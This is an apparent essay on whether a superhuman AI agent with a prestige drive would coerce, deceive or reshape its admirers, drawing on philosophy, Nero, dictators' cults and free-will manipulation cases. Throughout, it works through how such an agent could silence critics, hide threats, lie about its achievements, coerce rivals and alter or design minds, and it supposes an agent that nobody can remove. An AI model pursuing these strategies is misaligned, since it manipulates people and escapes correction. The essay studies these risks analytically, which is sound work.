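Jean-Paul Sartre moved the argument from fighting to love in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). He wrote that a lover wants to "possess a freedom as freedom", rather than own the beloved as one owns a thing. A tyrant, by contrast, is content with fear. If he courts his subjects' love, he does it for political reasons and stops as soon as he finds an easier way to control them. A lover would feel humiliated to learn that the beloved's passion was purely mechanical. HuffPost's *Sartre on Love, Sexual Desire and Relationships* quotes his remark that if Tristan and Isolde fall in love because of a potion, they are "less interesting".

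Sartre thought that a lover wants the beloved to love him freely but not to be free to leave. Nobody could have both, in his view, which is partly why he described love as a conflict and did not think that wanting to be loved freely makes lovers respect each other's freedom. An agent that wanted free admiration might have the same trouble, because free admirers can change their minds. If it also wanted their admiration to be permanent, it would be tempted to look for the smallest interference that would secure it.

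In *The God as Teacher and Saviour*, a chapter of *Philosophical Fragments* (1844), Kierkegaard imagines a king who loves a humble maiden. The king is an imperfect analogy for Kierkegaard's real subject, which is how God could win human love without overwhelming people. The king has not threatened anyone, but every statesman fears his anger, foreign states send ambassadors to congratulate him, and no courtier dares to object to the marriage. He worries that the maiden will never be confident enough to forget that he is a king and she was poor. He cannot discuss this with his courtiers, because they would tell him she should be grateful for the rest of her life.

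One solution would be for the king to appear at the maiden's cottage in all his splendour, so that she forgot herself in admiration. Kierkegaard comments that this "might have satisfied the maiden, but it could not satisfy the king". The king could also dress as a beggar, but then he would be deceiving her. Kierkegaard concludes that only God could solve the problem, by truly becoming a servant instead of dressing as one.

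The story shows how power can spoil admiration even when the one who holds it makes no threats. People living with an agent that nobody could stop would know what it could do to them, and some would praise it as a precaution. To find out what they really thought, the agent would have to convince them that criticism was safe, and an ordinary promise might not be enough.

Kierkegaard's reason for rejecting the splendid visit is less useful to anyone designing a prestige-seeking agent. The king refuses to dazzle the maiden because he loves her and wants her glory more than his own. An agent that seeks admiration for itself has the opposite motive, so it might want the maiden to be lost in admiration.

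### Why nobody can admire on command

Hegel, Sartre and Kierkegaard are mostly concerned with what a master or a lover wants. Later writers have tried to explain why he cannot get it by threats. *States that are essentially by-products*, a chapter of the social theorist Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983), describes mental and social states that arise only from actions done for other reasons, because trying to produce them gets in the way. One example is spontaneity, since a man who acts "spontaneously" on someone's orders is merely obeying. Elster thought that winning admiration was similar, and he made it an axiom that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress".

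Brennan and Pettit (2000) argue in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* that Elster's axiom is too strong. A pianist who is obviously showing off may seem immodest, but she still shows how well she can play. The axiom works better for virtues, because if I believe that someone is being kind to impress me, I have less reason to expect kindness when nobody is watching. Even then, people do not hold the motive against him very much. Brennan and Pettit suppose, for the sake of argument, that Oskar Schindler saved his Jewish workers from the Nazis because he could not bear their low opinion of him. We would still admire him far more than a less vain man who did nothing.

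People who knew that engineers had given an agent a drive for prestige could fully admire its cures and still doubt its kindness. The agent could still gain prestige, but a reputation for brilliance would be easier to gain than one for goodness.

Threats face a more serious difficulty because esteem is involuntary. Brennan and Pettit (2004) describe the simplest case as one person doing something and another seeing it and immediately and spontaneously forming a good or bad opinion. The observer can often choose whether to look, but not what to think of what she sees. She therefore can't sell her good opinion, and the abstract of Brennan and Pettit's *The Economy of Esteem*, the book that grew out of this work, calls esteem "an untradable commodity". For the same reason, she can't give it up under threat. With a gun to my head, I can hand over my wallet and say that I admire the gunman, but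 I can't make myself admire him.

If esteem is involuntary, it is hard to define free admiration as admiration a person could have withheld. A music lover cannot decide to be unmoved by a great pianist. Her admiration is free if she would have thought less of a worse performance and nothing would have stopped her from doing so. A threat gives people a reason to *say* that the performance was good, but no reason to believe it.

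### The argument in steps

Put together, these writers offer an argument that an agent might accept from its own point of view:

1. The agent wants people to think well of it, and would not be satisfied if they only behaved as though they did.
2. What people think of the agent depends on how good it seems to them, and threatening them does not make it seem any better.
3. So threats produce praise and obedience, but not admiration.
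4. The agent can tell the difference and does not hide it from itself.
5. So threats are no use to it as a way of getting admiration, and it will not make them.

The claim that compelled admiration is worthless assumes that the agent wants admiration to be freely given, and no philosophical argument can guarantee that it does. Hegel thought that any self-conscious being needs recognition from an independent mind, but a terrified crowd would satisfy an agent whose reward function responds to applause or high ratings.

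The second step has exceptions. Some people are impressed by the ability to hurt others, although it did little for people's status in the survey by Durkee and colleagues. A community that has to repeat the agent's praises for years may also come to believe them, especially once it includes children who have never heard anything else. The threat has then worked indirectly, by controlling what people hear. But the second step is hard to deny for a person who knows he is speaking under threat and remembers what he thought before, and it establishes that compelled deference is not prestige.

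Whether the agent can tell the difference depends partly on how it finds out what people think. Suppose half the people in a town admire it. When nobody threatens them, 80 per cent of the admirers say so, and so do 10 per cent of the others, out of politeness. The chance that a townsman who praises the agent really admires it is then

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

If a threat makes everyone praise the agent, the chance that a person who praises it really admires it falls to 0.5, which is what it was before that person spoke. The agent hears more than twice as much praise but learns nothing from it. A human tyrant who relies on what people tell him is in this position, and may end up knowing less about his own standing than any of his subjects. A superhuman agent could perhaps read people's real opinions from their faces, private messages or brain scans, and would then see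 that its threats had failed.

But an agent can know this and be unmoved, if its reward function keeps responding to smiles that the agent knows are forced. It might also arrange not to know, as a ruler might enjoy applause without asking how his police obtained it. So an agent will stop compelling admiration on these grounds only if it wants genuine admiration, can recognise it, and is honest with itself about whether it has it.

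### What threats can still buy

Even an agent that met all of those conditions might go on threatening people, because the last step of the argument does not follow from the others. The argument shows that I cannot make you admire me by threatening you, but I might still have reason to threaten you, since you may have other things I want and your fear may affect what other people think of me.

The master may be content with service. Hegel says that the master enjoys things "without qualification and without reserve" while the bondsman does the work of making them, and Sartre's tyrant is happy with fear. A superhuman agent with its own machines would need human labour less than any master in history, so service would tempt it less. It might still want people's land or energy, though, and if it took these by force, it would lose only the admiration of the people it robbed. If they had never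 admired it much, it would lose little. They also couldn't count on the consolation that Hegel gives the bondsman, who gains a "mind of his own" by shaping things through his labour, because the agent might not have any work for them.

Threats can also produce real admiration among people who are not threatened. Brennan and Pettit point out that although people cannot esteem someone at will, they can choose to do things that lead to esteem, such as praising him in public or lending him their good name by appearing at his side. Because these acts are voluntary, a threat can extract them. An outsider from the next town who does not know about the threat will take each empty compliment as seriously as if the speaker were free. In the example above, he would be about 89 per cent sure that any one compliment was sincere, and after hearing the whole town he would have almost no doubt.

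Attention is the third of these services, and compelling it can even change the opinion of the person under threat. Brennan and Pettit describe a writer who is anxious to impress a reader. The reader can look at the books the writer is proud of, or at the embarrassing ones he wrote when he was young. An agent could force people to study its best work and forbid them to look into its failures. Their verdict would still be their own, in the sense that nobody had ordered them to reach it. Schools make children read Shakespeare, and some of them come to admire him sincerely. The argument's third step is therefore too simple, because an agent that cannot compel admiration directly may still be able to use threats to create the conditions that produce it.

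Threats may be most useful for silencing critics. In a town of 1,000 people where 600 admire the agent, threatening the other 400 will not make them admire it, but it loses no admiration either, provided the 600 do not find out or do not mind. The 600 also stop hearing criticism that might change their minds. Brennan and Pettit write that people competing for esteem ordinarily want those who think badly of them to feel inhibited from saying so.

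An agent could also gain esteem by coercing its rivals. In Brennan and Pettit's account, esteem is largely comparative because we judge people against what is normal for their group. People think highly of a householder who sweeps the pavement outside her fence if nobody else does it, but much less highly if everybody does. An agent that wanted to be admired for its generosity could therefore frighten other benefactors into giving less. It would then look more generous without giving more, and its admirers might never learn why others gave so little.

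Several of these methods depend on hiding the threat. Brennan and Pettit describe hidden exchanges of praise for favours, which they call cynical but successful, since an audience that does not know about the bargain takes the praise as sincere. A hidden threat can deceive an audience in the same way, but not the victim, who has to know about the threat for it to affect what he does. The agent that made the threat also knows the truth. If it wants to be admired by people who are not deceived, a hidden threat defeats its purpose as surely as an open one.

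An agent might also keep its threats in reserve. Brennan and Pettit think that most people pursue esteem in a "virtual" way, meaning that the desire for it changes what they do only when they risk losing it. A researcher may work from habit and real interest without thinking about his reputation, yet he would soon change course if his colleagues stopped respecting him. Similarly, an agent could treat people well for as long as they admired it, and resort to force only if their opinion turned. Until then its admirers would be sincere, and observers could not distinguish it from an agent that would accept rejection. But none of its admirers could safely change his mind, so their admiration would not count as free, and they might have no way of knowing it.

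### Changing what people think

The case against compulsion depends on a difference between what people say and what they think. A threat they know about changes only what they say. Persuasion can change what they think as well. If the agent lies about its cures so skilfully that everyone is impressed, their good opinion is mistaken but sincere, and as immediate and involuntary as any that Brennan and Pettit describe. People bred for devotion would also mean their praise, and an agent that manufactured admirers could try to build minds whose praise was always sincere.

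Some of the same philosophers would object to these methods too. Hegel could say that a remade mind is even more dependent than a bondsman's. Sartre's remark about the potion applies to perfectly sincere love, and Kierkegaard says of love that it "does not alter the beloved, it alters itself". But the gunman's problem was that his victim could not admire him on command, and an agent that can alter minds does not have that problem. It would turn down the potion only if it cared where people's admiration came from as well as whether they meant it. An agent that cared only about sincerity might accept the whole argument against threats and conclude that it should use the potion instead. Whether altered or designed admirers could ever be free is a separate question.

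## What have people done with their admirers once they had power over them?

Many rulers who had the power to demand praise went on demanding it until they died or lost office. If compelled admiration is worthless to the person who compels it, they should eventually have lost interest. Some may never have noticed that the praise was empty, but others plainly did, and wanted it for reasons that had little to do with being admired.

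### Nero and the judges

Nero, who ruled the Roman empire from AD 54 to 68, is a good test case because he wanted people to admire him for a skill. He sang to the lyre and wanted to win prizes for it in contests with rules and judges. The fullest accounts are Suetonius's life of Nero (online in translation at Fordham University) and Book XVI of Tacitus's *Annals* (online at Lumen Learning), which describes a festival in Rome.

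Nero trained his audience as carefully as he trained his voice. Suetonius says he lay on his back with a lead plate on his chest to strengthen his voice, and gave up fruit because singers thought it harmful. After some visitors from Alexandria delighted him with their rhythmic clapping, he recruited more than 5,000 young men to learn their methods, which had names such as "the bees" and "the roof-tiles". Their leaders earned 400,000 sesterces each, enough to meet the property requirement for a Roman knight.

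Nero let nobody leave the theatre while he sang in the Greek contests. Suetonius repeats stories of women giving birth there, and of exhausted listeners who jumped off the wall or played dead to be carried out. At the festival in Rome, according to Tacitus, soldiers stood among the seats and hit people who clapped out of time, many of them visitors from country towns who didn't know the rhythms. Spies noted which spectators looked glum. Vespasian, who later became emperor, supposedly came close to ruin because he had closed his eyes.

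This should have satisfied someone who wanted only applause, but Nero still behaved like a nervous competitor. Before singing, he respectfully told the judges that he had done all he could and the rest was up to fortune, and he worried when some of them kept quiet. He wiped sweat from his forehead with his arm because the rules banned handkerchiefs. Once he dropped his sceptre during a tragedy and was terrified of being disqualified until his accompanist swore that nobody had noticed.

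Nero had little reason to worry about losing. At Olympia he fell out of a ten-horse chariot, gave up before the end of the course and received the crown anyway. Suetonius says that Nero bribed his best rivals. He mentions no bribe to the judges beforehand, though Nero gave them Roman citizenship and a large sum of money when he left Greece. The judges can hardly have needed a bribe to know which verdict was safe. Tacitus makes a similar point in Lumen Learning's *Annals, Book XIV*. Nero offered Roman knights huge sums to appear in the arena, and Tacitus observes that a gift from someone who can give orders carries the force of an order.

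Before the festival in Rome, the Senate offered Nero the singing prize in advance, hoping to avoid the scandal of an emperor on stage. He turned it down, saying that he would compete on equal terms and win an "honestly earned distinction". He seems to have wanted to win the contest, not just to have the prize. But he wasn't prepared to lose, so he kept the rules and the judges while making sure that he would win.

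Tacitus calls Nero's anxiety in front of the judges "feigned", while Suetonius treats it as real. If Suetonius is right, Nero had persuaded himself that the contests were fair. If Tacitus is right, he knew they weren't fair but wanted other people to think they were. Either way, as the philosophers would have predicted, applause that everybody knew was forced did not satisfy him. He responded by hiding the compulsion, from himself or from others, rather than by setting his audience free.

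Nero could have found out what people thought of his singing by performing anonymously, much as Doris Lessing later tested her reputation by submitting novels under a false name. Instead, when he played heroes and gods, he had the masks made to look like his own face. He also treated men as friends or enemies according to how lavishly they applauded, so he could not learn from their applause what they thought of the music.

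Some of Nero's admirers were probably sincere, but because he made everyone clap, he had no way to learn how many would have clapped anyway. Tacitus concedes that the crowd in Rome may really have been enjoying itself. The archaeology magazine Minerva reports that some of the graffiti at Pompeii was favourable to Nero, and according to The Art Newspaper, even Suetonius acknowledged that some people sincerely mourned him.

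These stories come from hostile writers. Tacitus was a boy when Nero died, and Suetonius was born around then. As Prospect explains, both wrote for and about the senatorial elite, and some historians now think that hardly any of the damaging anecdotes can be trusted, because they closely resemble the standard insults of Roman politics. The two writers sometimes disagree. Suetonius says Nero kept singing while an earthquake shook the theatre in Naples, but Dickinson College Commentaries notes that in Tacitus the theatre collapsed while empty and nobody was hurt. Seeing an emperor on stage also shocked Roman aristocrats, but it may not have shocked ordinary people in the same way.

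The births and the fake deaths may therefore be jokes that people exaggerated as they retold them. It is easier to believe that Nero competed in public and kept a trained corps of applauders, since both writers describe it and an emperor could hardly have done it in secret. Nobody can check what he felt while he waited for a verdict, so his case is best treated as an example of how somebody *could* want earned admiration and still compel it. That is enough to show that wanting earned admiration does little by itself to protect admirers.

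### What leader cults are for

Nero's spies looked for disloyalty as well as poor applause. This political use of praise is much easier to see in the personality cults of modern dictators.

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a dictator, the less he knows about which of them might overthrow him, and the more reason he has to fear them. Wintrobe argued that dictators therefore seldom rely on repression alone, and also overpay the people whose support they need most, hoping that some of the loyalty they get in return will be real.

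Timur Kuran, another economist, gave the name "preference falsification" to misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, he used a small numerical example to show how suddenly it can end. Imagine a society of ten people who all privately dislike their ruler to some degree. Each will protest only once a certain share of the population is already protesting, and the shares they require are

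0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent.

The first person protests whatever the others do, which brings the opposition to 10 per cent. Nobody else will join so small a protest, so the ruler appears to have the support of the other nine. Suppose the second person has a bad week and will now join at 10 per cent instead of 20. The opposition grows to 20 per cent, which is enough for the third person to join, then the fourth, and so on until nine out of ten are protesting. A slight change in one person's mood has brought down a ruler who seemed overwhelmingly popular.

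Something like this happened to Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania. On 21 December 1989 he addressed a crowd that his officials had assembled in Bucharest to cheer him. People began to boo on live state television. He fled by helicopter the next day, and a firing squad shot him on Christmas Day. A ruler who believes forced praise can be killed as a result, and most dictators know enough about their predecessors to distrust it.

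In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen offered an explanation of why rulers keep demanding praise that few people believe. Official rhetoric in Hafez al-Assad's Syria hailed him as, among other things, the country's "premier pharmacist". Hardly anybody believed this, but Wedeen argued that the regime only needed people to behave *as if* they did. Because a citizen who repeats an absurd claim is unlikely to believe it, repeating it shows that he will do as he is told. Neighbours who see this become less likely to think that a protest would find support. In Kuran's example, such displays keep people from learning how many others are close to joining a protest.

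Haifeng Huang (2015) found some support for this view in *Propaganda as Signaling*, a study of students at a Chinese university. Students who knew more of the government's propaganda thought the government was more capable of keeping order and were less willing to take part in dissent, but they did not think the government was better. A result from one university may not hold in every dictatorship, but this one is hard to explain if propaganda works only by making people believe it.

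Praise of this kind tends to become more extravagant over time, a process the political scientist Xavier Márquez calls "flattery inflation". If officials can show loyalty by calling the leader wise, soon they all do it, and it no longer distinguishes anyone. An ambitious official then calls him a genius, and the others have to follow, because anyone who still calls him merely wise looks lukewarm. Each of them would be better off if they all stopped, but the first to stop would risk looking disloyal.

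The leader may not be able to stop the praise either. In *Moscow 1937*, the German novelist Lion Feuchtwanger reported that he had complained to Stalin about the tasteless way people worshipped him. Stalin shrugged, said that workers and peasants had been too busy to develop good taste, and suggested that saboteurs might be behind some of it. He may have enjoyed the cult more than he admitted, but even if he had wanted less praise, an official who praised him less would have been taking a serious risk. Praising a ruler too much could also be dangerous. In Suetonius's life of Caligula, a man offered his own life in exchange for the sick emperor's recovery, and Caligula made him keep his promise after getting better.

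Charles Crabtree, Holger Kern and David Siegel argued in *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma* (2020) that a ruler can learn something useful from even forced praise when he is choosing subordinates. They assume that insincere praise is unpleasant to give, more so for some people than for others. It bothers someone less if he is loyal to the regime, and so half believes the praise, or if he has no scruples about lying. A ruler can therefore use a personality cult to screen for these two kinds of people.

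Suppose that 100 people want a government post and half of them are loyal to the dictator. If threats make all 100 take part in the cult, the dictator can't tell who is loyal. Suppose instead that people who refuse to take part only lose their careers, and that the rituals are so degrading that 30 of the 50 disloyal candidates refuse. Then 50 of the 70 who take part are loyal, or about 71 per cent. The other 20 can lie without discomfort, and the dictator may have jobs for them too.

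Even a ruler with no vanity would have good reasons to run a personality cult, since it identifies useful servants and discourages revolt. Such cults are therefore poor evidence of whether forced praise satisfies a wish for prestige. Nero's singing is better evidence about that wish because it did him so little political good. It offended the aristocrats whose support he needed, and he stayed in Greece for the contests even after one of his officials reminded him that he was needed in Rome.

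### Leaders who fear losing their position

Historical rulers usually wanted power as well as admiration, so it is hard to tell which desire led them to mistreat people. Psychologists have tried to separate the two desires in the laboratory.

Jon Maner and Nicole Mead (2010) reported five experiments in *The essential tension between leadership and power*. Questionnaires measured each student's desire for dominance, meaning how much they enjoyed controlling other people. The researchers then put some students in charge of a group, with authority over its task and rewards. They told some of these leaders that their position was permanent, and others that they might lose it to another member. The leaders made choices that could help the group or protect their own position, such as how much useful information to share.

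Most leaders did what was best for the group. But leaders who both scored high on the desire for dominance and believed they could be replaced withheld information the group needed, excluded a highly skilled member, or gave a capable member a role with no influence. They stopped doing this when the group was competing against a rival group.

In *Divide and conquer* (2014), Charleen Case and Maner found similar behaviour in four further experiments. Dominance-minded leaders whose position was insecure limited how much their subordinates could talk to each other, put them in separate rooms, and tried to stop them from becoming friends. They did this mainly to talented subordinates, the ones most likely to replace them. Leaders who wanted respect and admiration more than control did not show the pattern in either set of experiments.

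Dominant people have some reason to feel insecure. *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy* (Cheng, 2020) describes a four-month study of student project teams. Dominant members had a lot of influence at first but had lost most or all of it by the fourth week, even though their teammates still considered them dominant. Prestigious members gained influence throughout the study.

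These results are encouraging for a designer deciding which human motives to copy. They suggest that the wish to control people causes much of the harm that leaders do to their own groups, and that a designer could install the wish to be admired without the wish to control. However, the leaders were students who held power for less than an hour over people they had no history with. The experiments threatened the leaders' positions but not anyone's reputation for being good at something. Prestige-minded leaders also have their own weakness, a tendency to pander.

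Nero attacked people who threatened that kind of reputation. He flattered his rivals to their faces and slandered them behind their backs. According to Suetonius, he also had the statues of earlier winners pulled down with hooks and thrown into latrines, so that no trace of other victors would remain. Those winners, most of them probably dead, could not have taken his throne and could only have made his victories look less impressive.

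### Big Men and their followers

People who live in small communities have usually been able to restrain those they admire. In parts of Melanesia, the most influential man is a "Big Man", who has no office or inherited title. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) describes how such a man first earns respect for gardening, public speaking, bravery or magic. People begin to follow his lead, and he organises them to produce more than they would separately. He then gives away the proceeds, which puts others in his debt and attracts more followers. His main sphere of influence rarely exceeds 80 people.

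A Big Man cannot order his followers about, because they would leave him for someone else. But Henrich and colleagues explain that having followers can give him the power to coerce others. The people closest to him are relatives, or admire his skill and want to learn from him. Around them are people who care less about his skill but benefit from what his group can do. Further out are people who obey because the group could hurt them. He therefore needs the sincere admiration of his neighbours to frighten people in the next valley.

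Other societies try to stop anyone from gaining that kind of power. In the Kalahari, a hunter who has killed several animals in a row will take time off to avoid envy, and his companions insult the meat he brings home to keep him from becoming proud. According to Zeng and colleagues, hunter-gatherers criticize and ridicule men who try to dominate others, and exile or execute them if that fails. They watch for early signs, such as giving orders or being selfish when sharing food.

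Prestigious leaders in these societies are usually generous, but that doesn't show that seeking prestige makes people generous. Henrich and colleagues built mathematical models to find out when evolution would produce such leaders. They start from the fact that learners copy many of an admired person's habits, including ones that have nothing to do with that person's success. When a prestigious person cooperates, his followers therefore cooperate too, and he shares in the benefits. Under these conditions, natural selection can favour genes that make prestigious people more helpful.

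But the models gave this result only in fairly small groups. They also produced little cooperation or generosity when followers deferred to the leader without adopting the leader's behaviour. A superhuman agent might have billions of admirers, few of whom could imitate anything it did, and it would not depend on their cooperation. The generosity of human Big Men is therefore weak evidence that a prestige drive would make such an agent generous.

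### Flattered executives and flunkies

Most powerful people today hear far more praise than they deserve, even though they threaten nobody with execution. To study the effects, Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed chief executives at large and medium-sized American companies, and the managers and directors around them, for *Set Up for a Fall* (2011). Executives who received more flattery and agreement from colleagues had a higher opinion of their own judgment and leadership. They were also less likely to change strategy when their companies were doing badly, which made them more likely to lose their jobs.

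Confident executives may attract flattery in the first place, and surveys cannot easily rule this out. But the finding fits Roos Vonk's work on why people seldom suspect praise aimed at themselves. It also shows how the self-defeat argument can fail in practice, since these executives had strong financial reasons to tell empty praise from sincere praise, and many apparently couldn't.

Steven Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain why powerful people end up surrounded by flunkies. They can choose their company, and it is pleasant to be around people who approve of you. Over time they keep the agreeable subordinates and lose touch with the others. No one has to intend this, and the powerful person may sincerely think he has found good colleagues.

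Byrnes's second reason is that Approval Reward is stronger when the other person seems important, so people near a powerful person badly want to please him, even if they would speak their minds elsewhere. An independent person can therefore become a flunky just by being promoted. Byrnes considers himself unusually frank, but the few times he has talked to famous people he admires, he has felt a strong urge to please and impress them.

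An agent that far exceeded everyone would be the most important presence in most people's lives, and it might leave nearly all of them unable to judge it competently, without threatening them or even wanting their flattery. They could leave at any time, and their affection might be real, so an agent that valued only sincerity would have no reason to correct this. To get honest verdicts, it might have to make itself less impressive, as Kierkegaard's king considered doing, or collect opinions without letting people know it was listening.

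### A ruler nobody can remove

Byrnes wrote a dialogue in which an imaginary pessimist and an imaginary optimist argue over whether people still behave well once they have great power. The pessimist suspects that people behave well partly because there is always some chance of getting caught, and that they behave badly when nobody can check them. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, stayed fairly sane and humble despite having a great deal of power.

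Lee is a useful counterexample to the idea that power always ruins people, but he is weaker evidence that a prestige drive would keep them decent. As the optimist concedes, his power was not absolute. He had to win elections, and a small trading city could not risk alarming foreign investors or its larger neighbours. His government also detained opponents without trial, and he sued critics for defamation. He did not attribute whatever restraint he showed to a wish to be liked. He agreed with Machiavelli that it is better to be feared than loved, saying "If nobody is afraid of me, I'm meaningless," and he considered leaders who worry about popularity polls weak.

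An agent that nobody could remove would not need to do much of what dictators do to their admirers. It would not need to find out who was plotting, screen officials for loyalty or make people recite absurdities so that others lost hope of resisting. It also would not need to isolate talented subordinates, as dominance-minded leaders did because they feared losing their position to them. To the extent that rulers abuse people because they fear being overthrown, the agent's security should make it less abusive.

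The same security would remove what eventually stops human rulers. Ceaușescu lost power because he misjudged his popularity, and flattered executives risk being fired. A Big Man who becomes greedy loses his followers and his ability to do harm. If the agent misjudged what people thought of it, or arranged not to know, it could stay mistaken indefinitely. In Maner and Mead's experiments, even insecure leaders put their members first when competing with a rival group, but this agent would have no rivals to fear.

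Its reputation could still be at risk, because people might get bored with its achievements or come to prefer somebody else's, and power alone would not prevent that. An agent with a strong prestige drive would therefore be in Nero's situation rather than Stalin's, anxious about its audience's opinion but not about its own survival. Nero responded by arranging contests he could not lose and then treating them as genuine, and a superhuman agent could make such contests much more convincing.

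The historical record probably makes a prestige-seeking agent look more dangerous to its admirers than it would be, because people do not become emperors or dictators at random. Many of them fought for the position, and those who inherited it grew up among people who had killed to keep it. They tended to want control for its own sake, and a designer could try to leave that desire out of an agent. No ruler has ever wanted only to be admired, so the record cannot show how such a ruler would behave.

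In another respect, history understates the danger, because the agent would be the first performer able to change its listeners until they loved the performance. Nero could lock the doors and teach people how to clap, but he couldn't make them enjoy the music, and some who were bored climbed over the wall to get out.

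## Would admirers who were bred, designed or altered to admire count as free?

An agent that could make people love its performances, but wanted their love to be free, would have to decide whether love from people it had created or altered counted as free. Philosophers of religion have long argued about a similar problem, because in the traditional picture God made the people whose free love he wants.

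### Could God have made people who always freely choose well?

Believers often say that human cruelty comes from people misusing the free will God gave them. Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, asked why God did not make people who "always freely choose the good". He argued that if a person can freely do right once, there is no contradiction in that person freely doing right every time, so an omnipotent God could have created people who did. He rejected the objection that a free person must sometimes go wrong, because freedom would then mean randomness, and random choices have no merit.

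The same reasoning applies to admiration. If people can freely admire the agent once, there is no contradiction in their freely admiring it all their lives, so perhaps the agent could build people who would. The point about randomness applies too. An admirer whose opinion depended on a coin toss could easily have had a different one, but the agent would learn nothing about its merits from her praise.

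Antony Flew made a similar case in the same year, in *Divine Omnipotence and Human Freedom*. He held that a person acts freely if he could have done something else had he chosen to, even if earlier causes settled what he would choose. This is a form of compatibilism, the view that people can be free in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 59 per cent accepted compatibilism or leaned towards it. If compatibilism is true, a maker could arrange the causes so that his creatures always freely did what he wanted.

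The best-known reply is Plantinga's, in *The Free Will Defence* (1965). He thought Flew was misusing the word "free" but was willing to accept his usage, and suggested that God might have wanted people whose actions are "unfettered", meaning both free in Flew's sense and not determined by earlier causes. Against Mackie, Plantinga argued that God could create free people who happen always to do right, but could not *bring it about* that they always do right, because then they would not be doing it freely.

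An all-knowing God could still look through the people he might create, see what each would freely do, and create only those who would never do wrong. Plantinga answered that every free person God could create might do at least one wrong thing. He only had to show that this is possible, not that it is true, because Mackie had accused believers of contradicting themselves.

That answer would not stop a maker who wants admirers. A God who wants a world without sin needs people who never sin, but the agent only needs people who are likely to admire it. In the first town, 600 of 1,000 people freely admire the agent. Suppose it predicts that 950 of every 1,000 people with a certain temperament would freely admire it, and it fills a second town with 1,000 such people. Each of them could refuse, and about 50 do. Even if the agent counts only admiration that is free in Plantinga's sense, it gets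 about 950 admirers from the second town, compared with 600 from the first.

Mackie also asked why God should not leave people alone while they choose well and intervene when they begin to choose badly. If God cannot intervene, he has made something he cannot control, which seems to limit his power. Mackie's solution was that an all-powerful being could give other beings independent powers, but would not be all-powerful afterwards. An agent that wanted its admirers to be able to refuse would similarly have to give up some of its power, or have a lasting reason not to use that power when they began to lose interest.

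The theologian John Hick came closest to discussing admiration in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). He granted that God could have made people who always freely treated one another well, but thought God could not have guaranteed that they would freely love him. Hick compared guaranteed love to the trust of a patient who has been told under hypnosis to trust the hypnotist and forget the instruction. The patient wakes up and trusts him sincerely, without feeling controlled. But the hypnotist knows where the trust came from, so it cannot mean to him what earned trust would.

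Hick therefore suggested that God creates people in a world where his existence is not obvious, so that they can come to him in their own way or not at all. Kierkegaard's king had a similar reason for not overawing the maiden. But Hick's argument depends on the hypnotist caring about what causes his patient's devotion. If he enjoyed devotion whatever its cause, he would have no reason not to hypnotize more people.

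### Professor Plum and the goddess

Philosophers who reject compatibilism use these stories about makers to argue against it. If someone secretly arranges for you to do something, you do not seem to be responsible for it. They claim that an ordinary person in a deterministic world is no more responsible, since causes he did not choose determine what he will do.

Derk Pereboom's version, which Gregg Caruso explains in *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, has four cases that differ only in the origin of Professor Plum's reasoning. In each, Plum decides to murder White for his own advantage, and he meets the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed for acting freely. He acts in character, feels no irresistible urge, and wants to have the desire he acts on. He would have decided differently if he had expected worse consequences for himself, and he can usually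 control his behaviour by thinking about right and wrong.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum thinks the matter over. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that he will decide to kill White as a result.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly, intending that he would one day make this decision.
3. Plum's community trained him to reason selfishly before he was old enough to resist.
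4. Plum had a normal upbringing, in a universe where the past and the laws of nature determine everything.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then challenges compatibilists to explain why Plum would become responsible between one case and the next. Programming Plum forty years before he acts instead of a few seconds before seems to make no difference, and neither does using a community instead of a laboratory. If no step makes a difference, Plum is not responsible in the last case either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

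John Martin Fischer, a compatibilist, objected that in the first case the reasoning is not really Plum's own. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, answered by making the interference as small as possible. In his example, Plum needs 15 extra units of selfishness to decide to kill White, and the neuroscientists supply exactly 15. If Plum had just heard that a journal had accepted his paper, he would have needed 16, and he would have spared White. Pereboom points out that bad news and bad smells can affect how people judge and behave, and we still regard their reasoning as their own. (Later attempts to repeat the disgust experiments have found little or no effect, but few people doubt that mood matters.) An agent could use the same method on a wavering admirer, by improving her mood just enough before she made up her mind.

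In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, the interference happens at conception. As De Marco and Cyr describe it in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of the universe and all its laws, so she puts together a fertilised egg that she knows will become Ernie, a man who will do what she wants at the right moment. Nobody interferes with Ernie after he begins to exist. An agent that designs admirers and then lets them live their own lives is in Diana's position.

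Michael McKenna responds by running the argument backwards. He starts with the ordinary Plum of the fourth case and says that an open-minded person would not yet know whether Plum is responsible. If the cases do not differ in any way that matters, we should be equally unsure about the first. McKenna and others also mention people who change suddenly without choosing to, such as some new parents. A mother who finds herself devoted to a baby she hardly knows did not reason her way there, but few people would say that her love is not her own.

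These arguments are about blame for decisions, and people do not decide to admire anyone. But they bear on admiration because they concern when an attitude belongs to the person who has it. Philosophers disagree about when it does, so an agent could not simply look up the right answer.

### Does it matter where an attitude came from?

Harry Frankfurt held that how freely a person acts depends on how his desires fit together now, not on the origin of the conditions that lead him to act. A man who takes a drug while wishing he did not want it lacks freedom of the will in a way that someone who is happy with his desires does not. On this account, an altered admirer who was pleased to find herself admiring the agent would be as free as anyone else.

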